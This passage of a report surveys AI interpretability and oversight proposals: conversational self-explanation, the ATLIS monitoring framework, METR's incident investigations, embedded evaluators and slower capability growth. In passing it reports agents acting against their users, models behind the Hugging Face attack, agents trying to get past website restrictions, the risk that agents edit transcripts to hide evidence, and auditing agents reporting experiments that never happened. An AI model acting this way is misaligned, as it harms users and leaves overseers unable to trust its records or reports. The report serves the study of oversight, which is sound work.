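In *Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) observe that AI systems are getting better at explaining themselves, and propose that models should actively help people understand them. During a conversation, the model would estimate what the user knows, identify where they are confused, and adapt its explanation, much as a teacher does. "Agentic" here means that the model takes an active part in the explanation, not that the proposal is specifically about explaining agents.

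This could narrow the gap in depth by helping people learn concepts that a model has and they don't, such as new chess strategies. Kim and colleagues also present it as a way to resist gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of society's work. They report no quantitative experiments, but suggest measuring whether people who talk to a model get better at improving its performance or predicting its behaviour.

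Zhu and colleagues object that the explanation depends on how the conversation goes. Two people who ask different follow-up questions may get different explanations, which makes the results hard to reproduce or compare. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions.

Zhu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that experts tend to trust explanations that fit what they already know, whereas laypeople put more weight on how accurately an explanation describes the model. An AI teacher with accurate information about its user's beliefs could therefore be especially convincing to experts even when it is wrong.

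Kim and colleagues' proposed measures partly address this, because they don't depend on whether the user finds the explanation convincing. If an explanation helps people predict a model's answers to new questions, it must contain some useful information about the model. It may still give the wrong cause, just as a chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful. The method also relies on the model's cooperation, so it suits learning from a model that has no reason to mislead people, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model has such a reason.

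### A framework for the whole system

A model that explains itself still can't account for a missing file or a bad summary by another model. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, propose a framework called ATLIS to close this gap in scope. It combines five layers of analysis with five stages in a system's life: pre-deployment, deployment, runtime operations, incident response and post-incident learning. The Vector Institute's *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems* gives each layer a task at each stage. These are the tasks for two of the stages:

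| Layer | While the system runs | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural monitoring | Compare the agent's actions with its normal pattern | Judge how serious the incident is and isolate the actions involved |
| Circuit analysis | Sample activations at important decisions | Trace the failure to activations or circuits |
| Abstraction bridging | Compare the agent's reasoning with what its developers expected | Find the plan, memory operation or reasoning step that went wrong |
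| Multi-agent analysis | Look for unusual messages and failed handovers | Decide whether one agent or the communication between agents was at fault |
| Safety and alignment | Check actions against set limits, then log, warn, block or shut down | Contain the harm and bring in people |

Operators could run behavioural monitoring all the time because it takes few resources. Full circuit analysis takes many more, so they would do it only after something had gone wrong. Before deployment, developers would decide what counts as a safe action, and after an incident they would use what they learned to adjust the monitors and limits.

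Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital system whose referrals to palliative care begin to diverge. Behavioural monitoring flags the drift, and the next three layers trace it to the weight the system gives to its stored memories and to a handover between components. The safety layer checks the system's limits and refers the case to a clinician. A method that explained one referral at a time would miss the cause, because the problem develops over a long series of interactions.

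The hospital case illustrates how the layers are supposed to divide the work, but it isn't an experiment. For the wrong refund described earlier, the framework's more intensive analysis might never begin, because paying €400 to a bank card is normal for an airline's service agent and behavioural monitoring would probably not flag it. The safety layer could have blocked the payment if the airline had given it the rule about vouchers, but that would have been a simple check that required no interpretability.

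ATLIS also depends on circuit analysis, which a hospital can't do on a closed model and which is still impractical for long runs. The framework gives organisations a sensible list of things to record and examine, but it doesn't improve the individual methods.

Zhu and colleagues' earlier paper suggests how to test such frameworks. Researchers would build systems with deliberate faults, ask experts to diagnose them, and measure whether the framework helps the experts prevent more failures than existing methods do. For ATLIS, the fairest comparison would be with experts who had only a complete log, since Anthropic's engineers found that good tracing was enough to diagnose many failures.

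Some researchers are building tools for smaller parts of the problem. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a long run by a research agent into a tree that shows which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons and the documents it produced. The user can also view a set of papers the agent found as a table or a graph. This could save an investigator a lot of reading, although the tree is only as reliable as the agent's stated reasons.

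### Complete records and independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record serious misbehaviour by agents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

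Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fix would address it.

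METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first.

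This proposal mainly addresses the gap in scope, because the records cover tools, messages and other agents as well as the model. If investigators can also run the model, they can learn more about why it acted, which narrows the gap in depth. The best evidence for this comes from comparing two investigations. Anthropic corrected its first explanation after rerunning Mythos 5, while Wijk and colleagues had no model to rerun and couldn't test their account in the same way.

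Investigations can also show that a model's worrying behaviour has an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. In the published cases where researchers investigated worrying behaviour further, they mostly found innocent explanations. The post calls this follow-up work "model forensics". Without it, a company might dismiss a real warning or retrain a model to fix a problem that didn't exist.

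Outsiders can learn much less without a company's help. Transluce publishes investigations of agents that leave traces on the public internet. In October 2026, it described what seemed to be agents searching historical newspapers through an online service, but couldn't identify the model or the operator. In another case, it named several models that had tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark tests, but didn't establish whether any succeeded.

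Records of agents' behaviour also need protection. An October post from METR argues that companies should treat the tools that make these records as security-critical, because AI systems may start to cover up evidence. METR employees also spent three weeks testing parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another three weeks testing OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. An agent that can edit its transcript can defeat an investigation that relies on that transcript, so at least one copy has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

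Even perfect records cannot prevent the incident they describe. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. By then, according to Hugging Face's analysis, the agents had carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore argues for placing outside evaluators inside companies, with the same access as employees. Testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research would benefit from the change because it is preparing to do this kind of work, but its point about timing is correct.

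Closer access can also make evaluators more dependent on the company. The news article *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises questions about independence and transparency under this arrangement. METR's right to say when redactions affect its conclusions partly addresses these questions, but a company can still decline the next investigation. Legislation could remove that choice, and Amodei has now proposed some.

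### Slower growth in capability

Researchers would have more time to understand AI models if the models improved more slowly. In an open letter on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei went further in September, arguing that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

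Amodei's November essay turns this into principles for legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company normally took six months to build each model with the help of the last, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months and slow progress by a third.

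The proposal addresses only the gap in time, and no one has directly tested whether it would work. The best evidence that it is needed comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities there are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. If interpretability research had stayed at its old pace, each year would now add roughly two years' worth of new capability to explain. AI may be speeding up interpretability research too, but METR's estimate doesn't cover that.

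Some critics consider the proposals self-serving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic, the company he runs, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit.

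The November plan partly addresses Karpf's criticism, because it would give the government power over Anthropic's own training. Anthropic could still gain from rules that suit a large company better than a small competitor. That doesn't show the rules are wrong, but it gives legislators good reason to take advice from people with less at stake.

Other critics think the measures are too weak. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller experiments continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Amodei's 2025 dates imply that reliable interpretability will arrive at least three years after powerful AI, and even a full six-week postponement would be about 4% of three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,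 also complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

A slowdown could also delay the AI systems that researchers need for automated interpretability. Rules can reduce this problem by restricting some uses of a model but not others. Anthropic says it will experimentally wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. As described, this restriction doesn't apply to safety research, so interpretability researchers could presumably use the model first. Two weeks is very little time for interpretability research, but the same kind of rule could set a longer wait.

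| Proposal | Gap it addresses | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Time, and possibly depth | Agents found planted flaws in up to 58% of AuditBench investigations | Agents' reports need checking, and some describe experiments that never happened |
| Readable models | Depth, and possibly time | OpenAI's sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller on simple tasks | They need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute |
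| Explanation through conversation | Depth | No measured results from Kim and colleagues | A convincing explanation may be false |
| ATLIS | Scope | A worked illustration from a hospital | Nobody has shown that it beats a complete log |
| Records and investigations | Scope, and depth if investigators can run the model | Reruns of Mythos 5 overturned Anthropic's first explanation | Companies control access and much of what outsiders can publish |
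| Slower capability growth | Time | METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which supports the need but not the remedy | Voluntary steps so far gain very little time |
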